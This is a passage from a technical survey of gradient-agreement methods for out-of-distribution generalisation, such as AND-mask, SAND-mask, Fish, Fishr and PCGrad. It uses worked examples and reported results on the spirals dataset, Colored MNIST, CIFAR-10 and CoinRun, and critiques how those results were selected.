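The next table shows the sums in Agr-Sum, Agr-Rand and GradDrop divided by three, to put them on the same scale as the average.

| Rule | Result for b | Result for c | What happens to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 0.63 | moves with the average |
| AND-mask at τ = 1, Agr-Sum | 1.00 | 0 | stays still |
| SAND-mask at τ = 0.9 | 0.06 | 0 | stays still |
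| Agr-Rand | 1.00 | random, with standard deviation 1.00 | moves at random |
| GradDrop | 1.00 | 0.67 (95%) or −0.03 (5%) | usually moves with the majority |
| Gradient masked averaging | 1.00 | 0.21 | moves slowly with the majority |

The rules also differ in whether they can get the parameter out of a dead zone. At θ = 1.5 in the example with two losses, the gradients are 3 and −1.5. The signs are evenly split, so the AND-mask, the SAND-mask and gradient masked averaging all leave the parameter where it is, at any threshold above zero. Agr-Rand is undefined here because it calculates its standard deviation from the components that agree, and there are none. GradDrop steps towards the shared minimum two thirds of the time and away from it one third of the time, and the steps towards it are twice as long. It is the only one of these rules that reliably gets out, because its average step is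 that of ordinary gradient descent.

A disputed parameter that is not updated keeps whatever it has already learned, including shortcuts from pre-training. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) instead removes such weights from the network. It multiplies the gradient signs for each pair of domains, treats a product of −1 as a conflict, and prunes the weights that are most sensitive to the domain. The signs for c conflict in two of the three pairs, so c is a candidate for removal. Removing it would erase any shortcut it encodes, but also anything useful it contributes in environments 1 and 2.

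## Does agreement pick out the invariant mechanism?

Every rule so far treats agreement between gradients as a mark of the invariant mechanism. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The mechanism is the same in every environment, so the gradients that would improve it agree.
2. Shortcuts differ between environments, so the gradients that would strengthen them disagree.
3. A rule that blocks disagreeing components therefore leaves the model with only the mechanism to learn.

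Nobody knows exactly which features of photographs and medical scans are shortcuts, so a direct test of whether gradient agreement picks out the invariant mechanism needs a synthetic dataset, whose makers choose the shortcuts. Agreement works best on the spirals dataset, which Parascandolo and colleagues built to match the reasoning behind it. It fails on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut helps in both training environments and so its gradients agree.

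### Why the spirals suit a mask

In the spirals dataset, two coordinates hold the mechanism and 32 hold the shortcut. Each of the 32 environments has 1,280 examples and its own random shortcut vector, which changes sign with the label. Every test example gets its own vector, so a model that relies on the shortcut is right only half the time.

The mechanism's gradients agree almost by construction, because the spirals and their labels have the same distribution in every environment. If the shortcuts carried no information, the exact gradients would be identical.

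The shortcuts' gradients disagree just as reliably. If a linear rule on the shortcut coordinates starts with all its weights at zero, its gradient in each environment is a negative constant times that environment's vector, so the sign of each component is an independent coin toss. With 32 environments, a component's signs almost never all match, so a mask at τ = 1 blocks the rule completely.

Averaging gradients does not pick out the invariant mechanism. The 32 random vectors mostly cancel, but their average still points slightly towards each of them. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the linear rule already classifies about 84% of the training examples correctly.

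Parascandolo and colleagues checked whether the same contrast appears in a network with three hidden layers. They made one dataset by shuffling the spiral coordinates between examples, so that only the shortcuts were still related to the labels. They made another by shuffling the shortcut coordinates instead, so that only the spirals were. They then correlated the gradient from each shuffled dataset with the average gradient from the original data.

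The shortcuts dominated the plain average of the gradients. As the agreement threshold τ rose, their share fell, and near τ = 1 most of the surviving components carried signal from the spirals. Reversing the mask to keep only the components that disagreed sharply reduced the correlation with the spirals.

This experiment used 16 environments and a network with about 140,000 weights. If each gradient sign were a coin toss, only about four weights would have gradients with the same sign in all 16 environments. The result therefore supports both claims about which gradients agree, but only for randomly initialised networks. It does not show that agreement keeps tracking the spirals during training.

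### Spirals at test time

In the original experiments, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, while ordinary training stayed at chance. Domain-adversarial training, which trains features from which a second network cannot tell the environments apart, also failed. On the spirals, the shortcuts alone can satisfy that requirement. A linear rule that outputs +1 for one label and −1 for the other has the same distribution of outputs in every environment, even though it ignores the spirals.

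The way runs were selected makes the AND-mask's result somewhat less impressive. Parascandolo and colleagues searched over settings, took the best-performing run, and repeated it with 50 random seeds. To save computing time, they also stopped any run whose training accuracy exceeded 97% while its test accuracy was below 60%. Test data therefore influenced which runs continued, and a baseline that would have learned the spirals late was stopped before it could.

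Shahtalebi and colleagues reran the comparison in 2021 with 16 environments, holding out each one in turn for testing. They tried 20 random configurations per method, with three seeds each, and chose between them in two ways. Training-domain validation picks the configuration that does best on held-out data from the training environments. Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the one that does best on data from the test environment, which a real user would not have. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

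| Method | Average, training-domain validation | Average, oracle | Environment 0, training-domain validation | Environment 0, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8 | 94.2 | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.25 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 | 51.9 | 56.2 |

IRM stands for invariant risk minimisation. With training-domain validation, the AND-mask is far ahead and every other method is near chance. With oracle selection, ERM comes close to it, which might suggest that ordinary training can find the spirals and that the only difficulty is choosing the settings.

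The results for individual environments suggest a less flattering explanation, that oracle selection favours runs that were right by chance. If a test environment has one fixed shortcut vector, a linear rule that ignores the spirals gets either all of its examples right or all of them wrong. ERM's accuracy with environment 8 held out was 33.3 ± 27.2, which matches two runs at 0% and one at 100%. If each of 20 configurations had an even chance of scoring 0% or 100%, the probability that none would score 100% is about one in a million.

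In environment 0, by contrast, all four methods are close to 50% under training-domain validation, with error bars below one point. This would happen if each example had its own random shortcut, as in the original test set, because luck would then average out within a single run. Environment 0 was probably built that way. ERM stays at chance there even with oracle selection, so its average of 94.2% is poor evidence that it can solve the original problem.

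If this is right, environment 0 also made the other 15 tests easier, because it was in the training data for each of them and only the spirals could explain its labels. Some of the ERM runs that the oracle picked may have learned the spirals for that reason rather than by luck.

The AND-mask's average should be read with the same caution. The method scored at least 97.8% in 11 of the 15 environments other than environment 0, which is far too consistent to be luck. But in environment 0 it scored only 52.6%, or 63.5% with oracle selection, compared with perfect accuracy in the original experiments.

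The search over thresholds may be part of the reason. The rerun drew τ uniformly between 0 and 1. With 15 training environments, only values above 0.87 require unanimity, so only two or three of the 20 configurations would have had the setting that worked best originally. The mask can favour the spirals at the right threshold, but validation on the training environments gives little reason to choose that threshold, because the shortcuts are perfectly accurate there too.

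The SAND-mask did no better than chance without an oracle. Shahtalebi and colleagues write that it "barely matches" the AND-mask on this dataset, but their table has it 39 points behind. (Their paper also gives a version of the SAND-mask with the scale-free variance suggested earlier.)

Blocking updates on which gradients disagree can also keep a model from learning the mechanism. Shahtalebi and colleagues ran further tests of the AND-mask on the spirals, using its best known settings and 20 seeds. It failed without momentum, its accuracy fell when they added noise to the spiral coordinates, and some initialisations did much worse than others. Evidently, the gradients do not always agree on the way to the solution, even though the mechanism is the same in every environment.

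### Images with wrong labels

Parascandolo and colleagues next tested a case with no mechanism to find. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the training labels with random ones. An ordinary network can memorise such labels and reach nearly 100% training accuracy. If gradients from different images agree only on shared patterns, a mask should prevent this memorisation.

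CIFAR-10 has no environments, so each image in a batch of 80 served as its own environment. The experiment compared seven thresholds from 0 to 0.8, with two seeds each. Raising the threshold τ slightly above zero stopped the network from memorising. Networks trained on the correct labels with the same lenient masks still learned and generalised. At higher thresholds, training accuracy fell faster than test accuracy until the two were equal.

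The thresholds that made the difference were quite permissive. At τ = 0.05, 42 of the 80 signs must match, and about 74% of components with random signs would pass. At τ = 0.1, about 43% would. So the mask cannot have worked by removing nearly all random gradients, as it does on the spirals at τ = 1. Random labels are also harder to fit than correct ones, and any rule that slowed training could produce a similar contrast within each run's 80 passes through the data.

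In a second experiment, closer to a practical problem, the researchers shuffled 25% of the labels. A network trained the ordinary way memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled training images, the network trained with the mask matched the wrong labels less often than chance, because it usually predicted the true class.

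This is good evidence that agreement can separate a common pattern from isolated errors. But a shortcut that works on thousands of photographs is a different problem from a wrong label on one. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that the method extends to shortcuts, using an example from Arjovsky and colleagues in which 80% of cow pictures contain grass. They reason that if every picture is its own environment, grass is present in only 80% of them while the cow is present in all, so one dataset should be enough to learn that grass is not part of being a cow.

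Whether that works depends on the threshold τ. Suppose the gradient for a grass feature has one sign in 80% of the pictures and the opposite sign in the other 20%. The average sign is then 0.6, so the mask blocks grass only if τ is above 0.6. The best threshold in the experiment with wrong labels was 0.2, which would let grass through. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that raising τ is risky when labels are unreliable. If some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, a high τ may block the features of cows as well.

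### New levels of a video game

The CoinRun experiment tests generalisation in a less artificial setting. CoinRun is a platform game whose levels differ in layout, background and characters but share the same physics and goal. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained a strong player on the full range of levels for 400 million steps. They then trained a second network to imitate it, using 1,000 game states from each of only 64 levels. They tested the second network on 2,000 states, each from a different new level.

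The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two players' action probabilities, which is zero when they match. The researchers ran 1,024 trials each of ordinary Adam and the version with a mask over time, and compared the ten best runs of each by their lowest test loss. The masked runs did better, with test losses between 0.01652 and 0.01672 for the best five. Both searches could apply weight decay as a separate step, which helped both methods, so it does not explain the gap.

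Ranking the runs by test loss makes this an oracle comparison. It shows that masked training can do better when the settings and stopping point are chosen using results on the new levels. A user with only the 64 training levels would have to choose them another way, and on the spirals the method of choosing made a large difference.

The experiment also doesn't identify what the mask removed. No one labelled any feature of CoinRun as a shortcut, and the experiment had no counterpart to the shuffled spirals that would isolate one. A lower loss on new levels fits the argument, but a reduction in optimisation noise would also explain it.

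### A shortcut that helps everywhere

In all these experiments, the pattern to avoid was inconsistent across the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST with a shortcut that varies only in strength between the training environments. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that a classifier that judged shape perfectly would therefore be right 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of the examples in one training environment and 80% in the other. At test time it matches in only 10%.

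Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape during training, but very poorly at test time. In the original experiments, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test time, while a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test time. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) confirmed the cause by plotting the features that an ERM network had learned, which formed two clusters, one for each colour.

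*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, which makes it possible to follow the gradients by hand. Let the label y, the shape x₁ and the colour x₂ each be +1 or −1. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the mean squared error. Write a for the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.8 when they match 90% of the time, 0.6 when they match 80% of the time, and −0.8 when they match 10% of the time. The gradient components are

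shape: w₁ + 0.5a w₂ − 0.5

colour: w₂ + 0.5a w₁ − a

With both weights at zero, this gives:

| Feature | Training, 90% | Training, 80% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Colour | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

Both features have negative gradients in the training environments, and the conflict would appear only in the test environment, so the AND-mask lets both through and colour gets the larger update. The geometric mean hardly helps, since it gives 0.69 for colour, compared with 0.70 for the average. The SAND-mask at τ = 0.9 gives colour a weight of almost exactly 1, because the sizes of its two gradients, 0.8 and 0.6, are fairly similar.

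A full-agreement rule does eventually stop training. With small steps from zero, the weights end up as follows, and the last row shows the best model that uses shape alone:

| Model | Shape weight | Colour weight | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 10% |
| AND-mask, τ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 10% |
| Shape alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 75% |

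The mask reduces the colour weight slightly because the best value for it differs between environments. But colour still outweighs shape, so the model predicts from colour whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy is the same as ERM's.

The gradients for shape, the invariant mechanism, also stop agreeing once colour has a substantial weight. The best weight on shape in each environment depends on how reliable colour is there, so one environment's gradient pushes the shape weight down while the other's pushes it up. The mask then freezes the shape weight at 0.30, well short of the 0.50 it would reach in a model without colour. Whether the mechanism's gradients agree therefore depends on what else the model has learned.

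The training data do contain a clue, in the sizes of the gradients rather than their signs. A model that uses only colour has a best weight of 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, while a model that uses only shape has a best weight of 0.5 in both. IRM is designed to detect this kind of difference, but it can fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a simple set of two-bit environments in which the practical version of IRM does worse than ERM.

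Treating each image as its own environment makes the problem worse. In the two training environments combined, colour matches the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. At the start of training, the average gradient sign therefore has a magnitude of 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for shape. Any threshold between these values would block shape, the invariant mechanism, and keep colour, the shortcut.

### Results on Colored MNIST

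Shahtalebi and colleagues tested the masks on the three environments of Colored MNIST, holding out each in turn. They label the environments by how colour relates to the label, so −90% is the one in which the two match only 10% of the time. With training-domain validation, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | +90% held out | +80% held out | −90% held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
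| IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| AND-mask | 70.7 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 51.3 |
| SAND-mask | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.3 | 51.8 |

With −90% held out, ERM and the AND-mask both score 10.0%, which is what the two-bit calculation gives for a model that follows colour. IRM and the SAND-mask do essentially no better. Validation on the training environments favours models that use colour, so it discards any configuration that avoids colour.

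In the other two cases, one training environment has the colours reversed, and the colour gradients conflict. With +90% held out, they are −0.6 and +0.8 at the start, so the AND-mask blocks colour, as the argument predicts. But they also nearly cancel, averaging +0.1. In the two-bit model, ERM ends up with a weight of 0.50 on shape and only −0.08 on colour, so it classifies by shape too. The mask has no advantage here because both methods fail when the colour gradients agree and succeed when they cancel.

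Oracle selection changes the picture mainly for IRM:

| Method | +90% held out | +80% held out | −90% held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| AND-mask | 71.9 | 73.6 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| SAND-mask | 79.9 | 75.9 | 31.6 | 62.3 |

With −90% held out, the AND-mask and ERM differ by 1.5 points, and their error bars overlap. IRM scores nearly 30 points higher than ERM, and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, reaches 55.2%. IRM and VREx respond to the difference in strength that sign agreement does not measure, but both remain well below 75% and need test data to find good settings.

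IRM's settings are particularly hard to choose without test data. Ramé and colleagues list those used in the original Colored MNIST experiments, which came from a random search over 50 trials. The penalty weight starts small and rises to about 91,000 after 190 of the 501 training steps. Shahtalebi and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to decide when to make this switch without a representative test set.

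With oracle selection, the SAND-mask has a higher average accuracy than the AND-mask, but about two thirds of the difference comes from the case where the +90% environment is held out. The SAND-mask's accuracy there is 79.9%, which is above the 75% possible from shape alone, so the model must be using colour, which helps in that environment.

The mask should have blocked colour in this case, because colour's gradients conflict. Perhaps small batches, some with as few as eight examples, made the signs agree by chance often enough for colour to pass through the mask. Oracle selection then favoured the configurations that let colour through.

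In the paper's tables for Colored MNIST, four other methods have a higher average than the SAND-mask under each form of selection. IRM is one of the four in both cases, and with oracle selection it is more than five points ahead. The abstract nevertheless states that the SAND-mask significantly improves on the state of the art for this dataset.

The discussion section gives the improvement on Colored MNIST as about 6% and later mentions a gap of 15% on the same dataset. The SAND-mask beats the AND-mask by 0.5 points with training-domain validation and by 3.7 points with oracle selection. The 3.7-point lead is a relative gain of 6%, which may be the source of the 6% claim. No comparison between the two masks on this dataset gives 15%.

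### One environment that disagrees

The two training environments in Colored MNIST contain no disagreement about colour for a mask to find, so the dataset does not show that sign agreement is useless against a strong shortcut. Suppose there were ten training environments instead, nine in which colour matches the label 90% of the time and one in which it matches 40%. Colour would match in 85% of all examples, as in the two original environments combined, so the pooled data would have the same distribution and ERM would learn the same weights.

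With exact gradients, the AND-mask at τ = 1 would instead learn to use shape alone. At the start, the colour gradient is −0.8 in nine environments and +0.2 in the tenth, so the mask blocks colour. The colour gradients conflict throughout training, while the shape gradients agree until the shape weight reaches 0.5. The resulting model gets 75% on the reversed test, where ERM gets 10%.

A mask can beat an average in this kind of case because the shortcut dominates the pooled data but fails in at least one environment. The threshold must also be strict. At τ = 0.8, nine matching signs out of ten are enough, so colour would pass the mask and the advantage would disappear.

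The number of environments matters less than whether one of them contradicts the shortcut. A hundred environments in which colour matched the label between 60% and 90% of the time would still give colour gradients of the same sign at the start of training. Tests that vary the number of environments therefore also need to control how much the environments differ. The Rotated-Colored MNIST benchmark, from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), separates shape from shortcuts in both rotation and colour, and makes the training environments more varied without increasing the total amount of training.

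If a shortcut were equally reliable in every training environment, even the sizes of the gradients would not reveal it. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments of Colored MNIST, it would be as stable as shape and more accurate. The data and their environment labels would then provide no statistical reason to prefer shape. That reason would have to come from outside the training data, for example from knowledge that a digit's colour has nothing to do with its value.

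## Agreement measured by angle, variance or search

On Colored MNIST, a sign mask does not block the gradients for colour, because they have the same sign in both training environments and differ only in size. Several other methods compare whole gradients instead of counting signs, using the angle between two gradients, the distance between them, or the spread of gradients within an environment. These measures often disagree with sign counts and with one another.

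The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching components. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between matching components. The measures behave differently on these three pairs:

| Pair | Environment A | Environment B | Opposite signs | Cosine | Squared distance |
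|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed signs | (4, 2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 4 of 5 | 0.32 | 36 |
| Separate patterns | (4, 0.1) | (0.1, 4) | none | 0.05 | 30 |
| Unequal lengths | (4, 4) | (0.4, 0.4) | none | 1.00 | 26 |

The gradients' signs differ on four of the five parameters, so the AND-mask at τ = 1 updates only one. The cosine between the gradients is positive, so a rule based on angle detects no conflict and uses the plain average, (4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A small step along this average lowers the loss in both environments. In B, the changes to the four disputed parameters raise the loss by an eighth as much as the change to the agreed parameter lowers it.

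The separate patterns resemble the arrows and the handwriting in the chess books. Each environment supplies nearly all of the gradient for one parameter, but the signs match, so the AND-mask and a rule based on angle both update the two parameters in full. The geometric mean would shrink both updates from 2.05 to 0.63. The gradients of unequal length agree perfectly in sign and angle, but the squared distance between them is almost as large as for the separate patterns.

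If two gradients have matching signs in every component, every product in their inner product is positive, so their cosine cannot be negative and they do not conflict by angle. Gradients with some opposite signs often do not conflict by angle either. In the running example, the cosines between the three environments' gradients are 1.00, 0.26 and 0.27. None is negative, so a rule based on angle moves c by its full average of 0.63.

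### Penalising differences between gradients

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, add a penalty to the loss. In simplified form, training minimises

average loss + λ × (variance of the d gradients, summed over all parameters)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the running example the sum is 0.007 + 1.62 + 0.27 = 1.90. Parameter b contributes 85% of it, although the AND-mask treats b exactly like a. These nine gradients don't determine the update, however. Reducing the penalty means moving to parameters where the gradients are more alike, which depends on second derivatives.

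The penalty is meant to make the model's features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Koyama and Yamaguchi model each environment's predictor as one gradient step away from a shared predictor. The less these steps vary between environments, the closer the predictors are.

Equal gradients do not guarantee a correct model, as one of their examples shows. X₁ has variance 1, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is E × Y plus noise, where E varies between environments. The correct model has a weight of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂, but its gradient for the weight on X₂ is −2E, which differs between environments. The variance of the gradients across environments is zero only with a weight of 2 on X₁, which makes the predictions twice as large as they should be.

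Koyama and Yamaguchi's full objective avoids this error by measuring the loss after one more gradient step, which can bring the weight back to 1. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives the simplified objective, which omits that step. With a very large λ, minimising the simplified objective would give a weight near 2 and double the squared error.

Noise from small batches adds to the variance between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained on full batches and could not get a good model with smaller ones, which kept them from using larger datasets such as CIFAR-10.

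Variances, distances and angles have one clear advantage over signs, which is that rotating the parameter axes does not change them. Koyama and Yamaguchi tested what happens to the AND-mask when the inputs no longer line up with the invariant mechanism. They used small linear problems with five inputs for the mechanism and five for shortcuts, with and without multiplying the inputs by a matrix that mixes them. With five training environments, the test errors were:

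| Problem | ERM | AND-mask | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, inputs mixed | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Example 3, inputs mixed | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Mixing the inputs reduced the AND-mask's performance from almost perfect to about chance level, and using ten environments did not help. This is direct evidence that a sign mask depends on the choice of coordinates. But the mask was the only one of the three methods to solve Example 3 with five environments, and the variance penalty did little better than ERM on any of the four problems.

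### Rewarding a shared direction

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, instead reward a large inner product between gradients from different environments. Their objective is the average loss minus γ times the average inner product over all pairs of environments. They treat an inner product of zero or less as a conflict, because a step that helps one environment may not help the other.

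Minimising this objective directly also requires second derivatives. Their algorithm, Fish, approximates it with ordinary gradients:

1. Copy the model.
2. Go through the environments in random order, and update the copy with one gradient step on a batch from each.
3. Move the original model part of the way towards the copy.

The order of the steps produces the reward. Suppose there are two environments with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂. After a step of −αg₁, the gradient in environment 2 is about g₂ − αH₂g₁. Averaged over both possible orders, the copy moves by

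−α(g₁ + g₂) + ½α²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

The last bracket is the gradient of the inner product g₁·g₂, so this extra movement increases the inner product. Shi and colleagues prove that the movement points exactly along this gradient in the limit of small α. But a small α also makes the reward weak. With two environments, the movement corresponds to γ = α/4, which is 0.0025 for a learning rate of 0.01.

If the original model moves all the way to the copy, Fish is stochastic gradient descent on batches that each come from one environment. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) notes that MLDG, which repeatedly splits the training environments into a training part and a mock test part, also essentially maximises an inner product.

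Shi and colleagues illustrate the inner-product objective with four binary inputs. Half the examples have every input at 0 and the label 0. Another 40% have the label 1, with two inputs on: one shared across environments and one that differs between them. The remaining 10% have only the shared input on, and 70% of these have the label 0. ERM relies on the environment-specific inputs and gets 97% accuracy in training but 57% in a new environment, where a different input is on. The inner-product objective and Fish both get 93% in training and in the new environment. A full-agreement AND-mask starting from zero weights would also reach 93%, because each environment-specific input has zero gradient in the other training environment.

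A large inner product can also come from large gradients, so rewarding it can make training diverge. For example, if two environments have losses ½θ² and 10θ², their gradients are θ and 20θ, and the objective is 5.25θ² − 20γθ². If γ is above about 0.26, the objective falls without limit as θ grows, and training moves away from the shared minimum at θ = 0. Shi and colleagues normalised the inner product in their direct version to keep the gradients from exploding.

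### Comparing the spread within environments

Fishr, the penalty of Ramé and colleagues, compares environments by the variance of their gradients. Within each environment, it computes the variance of the individual examples' gradients for each parameter. The penalty is the average squared distance between each environment's list of variances and the mean of those lists.

Suppose a parameter has example gradients of 1, 1 and 1 in environment A and 3, 0 and 0 in B. The average gradient is 1 in both, so the environments agree perfectly under the sign masks, Fish and the gradient-variance penalty. The variances within the environments are 0 and 3, so Fishr applies a penalty. But Fishr does not compare the directions of the average gradients. Gradients of 1 and 3 in A and −1 and −3 in B have equal variances and incur no penalty, although they point in opposite directions.

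Ramé and colleagues chose gradient variance because it approximates curvature well near convergence. In a network trained with ERM on Colored MNIST, the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996. Fishr can therefore reduce differences in curvature without computing second derivatives of the average loss. Theory only partly supports the approximation, which assumes that the predictions approach the labels.

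Gradients also grow with the loss, so matching their variances pushes the environments' losses closer together. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for the bias of the final layer, Fishr's penalty compares the environments' mean squared errors. Fishr can therefore use differences in loss that sign masks discard, such as those on Colored MNIST, where a model that relies on colour has unequal losses in the two training environments.

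Storing a gradient for every example takes a lot of memory, so on real images Ramé and colleagues apply Fishr only to the last layer. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, Fishr then added 2.7% to the training time on PACS. They also smooth the variances over many batches, which reduces the noise that made small batches a problem for Koyama and Yamaguchi.

### Removing the conflicting part

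Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, leave the loss alone and edit the gradients. They designed their method, PCGrad, for models that learn several tasks at once. Two gradients conflict if their cosine is negative. PCGrad then subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other:

new gᵢ = gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

With more than two tasks, it repeats this for every pair in random order. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

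PCGrad gets through the dead zone in Safaryan and Richtárik's least-squares example, where the gradients at (1, 1) are (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Their inner product is −6 and each has a squared length of 10, so PCGrad changes them to (2.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 2.4). Their average is (1.6, 1.6), so gradient descent moves straight towards the shared minimum at the origin.

PCGrad gets stuck where two gradients are exactly opposite, because subtracting their conflicting components leaves nothing. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the total loss or at a point where the cosine is −1. They expect noise from small batches to make exact opposition rare in practice. With only one parameter, any two gradients of different sign are exactly opposite, so PCGrad behaves like a full-agreement mask.

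PCGrad is designed to speed up optimisation, not to protect against shortcuts. Yu and colleagues state that conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself, since the average gradient still lowers the total loss. They expect problems when conflict occurs together with high curvature and very unequal gradient sizes. In the chess example, the two books' gradients are (1, 3) and (1, 0), where the first component is for chess and the second for arrow-following. Their inner product is positive, so PCGrad leaves the average update for arrow-following at its full value of 1.5.

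*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad's random ordering matters for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

### New objectives and filtered updates

The gradient-variance penalty, Fishr and the inner-product reward change the objective, so they change where its minima lie. The AND-mask and PCGrad filter the updates instead, which leaves the average loss and its minima unchanged but alters the path training takes and the points where it can stop.

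A single parameter is enough to show the difference. Let the losses be ½θ² in environment A and 1.5(θ − 1)² in B. Their minima are at 0 and 1, and the average loss has its minimum at 0.75. With small steps, training ends here:

| Rule | From θ = −1 | From θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 1 × the squared distance between gradients | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Reward of 0.1 × the inner product | 0.86 | 0.86 |
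| AND-mask at τ = 1, or PCGrad | 0 | 1 |

The new objectives each have one minimum, and training reaches it from either side. Training with the filters stops as soon as the gradients have opposite signs, so the result depends on the starting point. As the distance penalty grows, the minimum of the objective that includes it moves towards 1.5, where both gradients equal 1.5. Both losses are four times as large at 1.5 as at 0.75, so making the gradients equal can increase the loss in every environment.

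If training has reached a minimum shared by all environments, every environment's gradient is zero, so neither a filter nor the gradient-variance penalty moves the model away from it. Shi and colleagues make this objection to the penalty. A combination of shortcuts that is optimal in each environment has no gradient variance, so the penalty does no more than ERM to rule it out. Fishr has the same problem if every example has a zero gradient, though noisy labels usually prevent that. A filter can help only before training reaches such a minimum, by steering it towards a different one.

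### Searching for agreement

In *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025), Ballas and Diou move the network's weights at random early in training, searching for a point where the environments' gradients agree. They then continue with ordinary training from there, leaving the loss and the gradient unchanged. They measure agreement by the lowest cosine between the gradients of any two environments.

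The search starts from a pre-trained network after a short warm-up. For each of 100 early batches it works like this:

1. Compute the loss and the lowest cosine.
2. Add a small random number to every weight.
3. Keep the new weights if the lowest cosine has risen and the loss has risen by less than 0.1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 250 trials, then take a normal training step.

The loss limit is looser than it looks, because each accepted point sets the reference for the next, so small increases can add up. The search is also expensive. It computes gradients at 25,000 trial points, whereas training on most of the datasets takes 5,000 steps. The size of the random changes matters, with larger ones lowering accuracy and smaller ones having little effect. (The best value is 0.0005 in the paper's text but 0.00005 in its table of settings.)

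On VLCS, the gradients continued to agree after the search ended, while under ERM their similarity stayed low. The search may therefore have reached a different region of parameter space. But it selects points by their agreement on a single batch, and some of that agreement will be specific to that batch. Ballas and Diou note that larger batches give more information about alignment.

They justify the search by arguing that agreement is necessary for invariance, because a model whose features do not depend on the environment should have the same expected gradients in every environment. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* proves a similar result for a particular family of domains. The argument does not always hold. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's example with X₁ and X₂, a model with weights of 1 and 0 makes invariant predictions, but its gradients differ between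 environments because the weight on X₂ is still free to change. Even where agreement is necessary, it is not sufficient, as colour in Colored MNIST shows.

### Worst cases and flat minima

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, measured the angles between Fish's updates and the gradients of individual environments. On Colored MNIST and PACS, the angles fluctuated considerably, and the updates were no better aligned than under ERM. They attribute this to Fish's sequential steps, which pull the model towards one environment after another.

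Their own method trains a separate copy of the model on each environment for a few steps and records how far each copy moves. It averages these movements, finds the mixture of them that the average serves worst, and adds a limited step in the direction of that mixture. The limit is κ times the length of the average movement, so κ = 0 gives the plain average.

Suppose two copies move by (3, 0) and (0, 1), and κ is 0.25. The average is (1.5, 0.5), and the extra step goes entirely to the neglected second direction, giving (1.5, 0.9). This balances the environments, but the two movements share no direction. If the second direction is a shortcut specific to its environment, the method strengthens that shortcut.

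Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, argue that alignment alone is not enough. They assume that training and test environments are random draws from one population, and that small random noise disturbs the final parameters. For a single parameter, the expected extra loss compared with the best possible parameter value is approximately

V/(2dh) + σ²h/2

Here V is the variance of the gradients between environments, h is the average curvature, d is the number of training environments, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With V = 0.6, d = 3 and σ² = 0.02, the alignment term is 0.10 and the curvature term is 0.01 when the curvature is 1. Reducing the curvature to 0.1 raises the alignment term to 1.0 and lowers the curvature term to 0.001. In a flatter landscape, the same difference in gradients means that the environments' minima are further apart.

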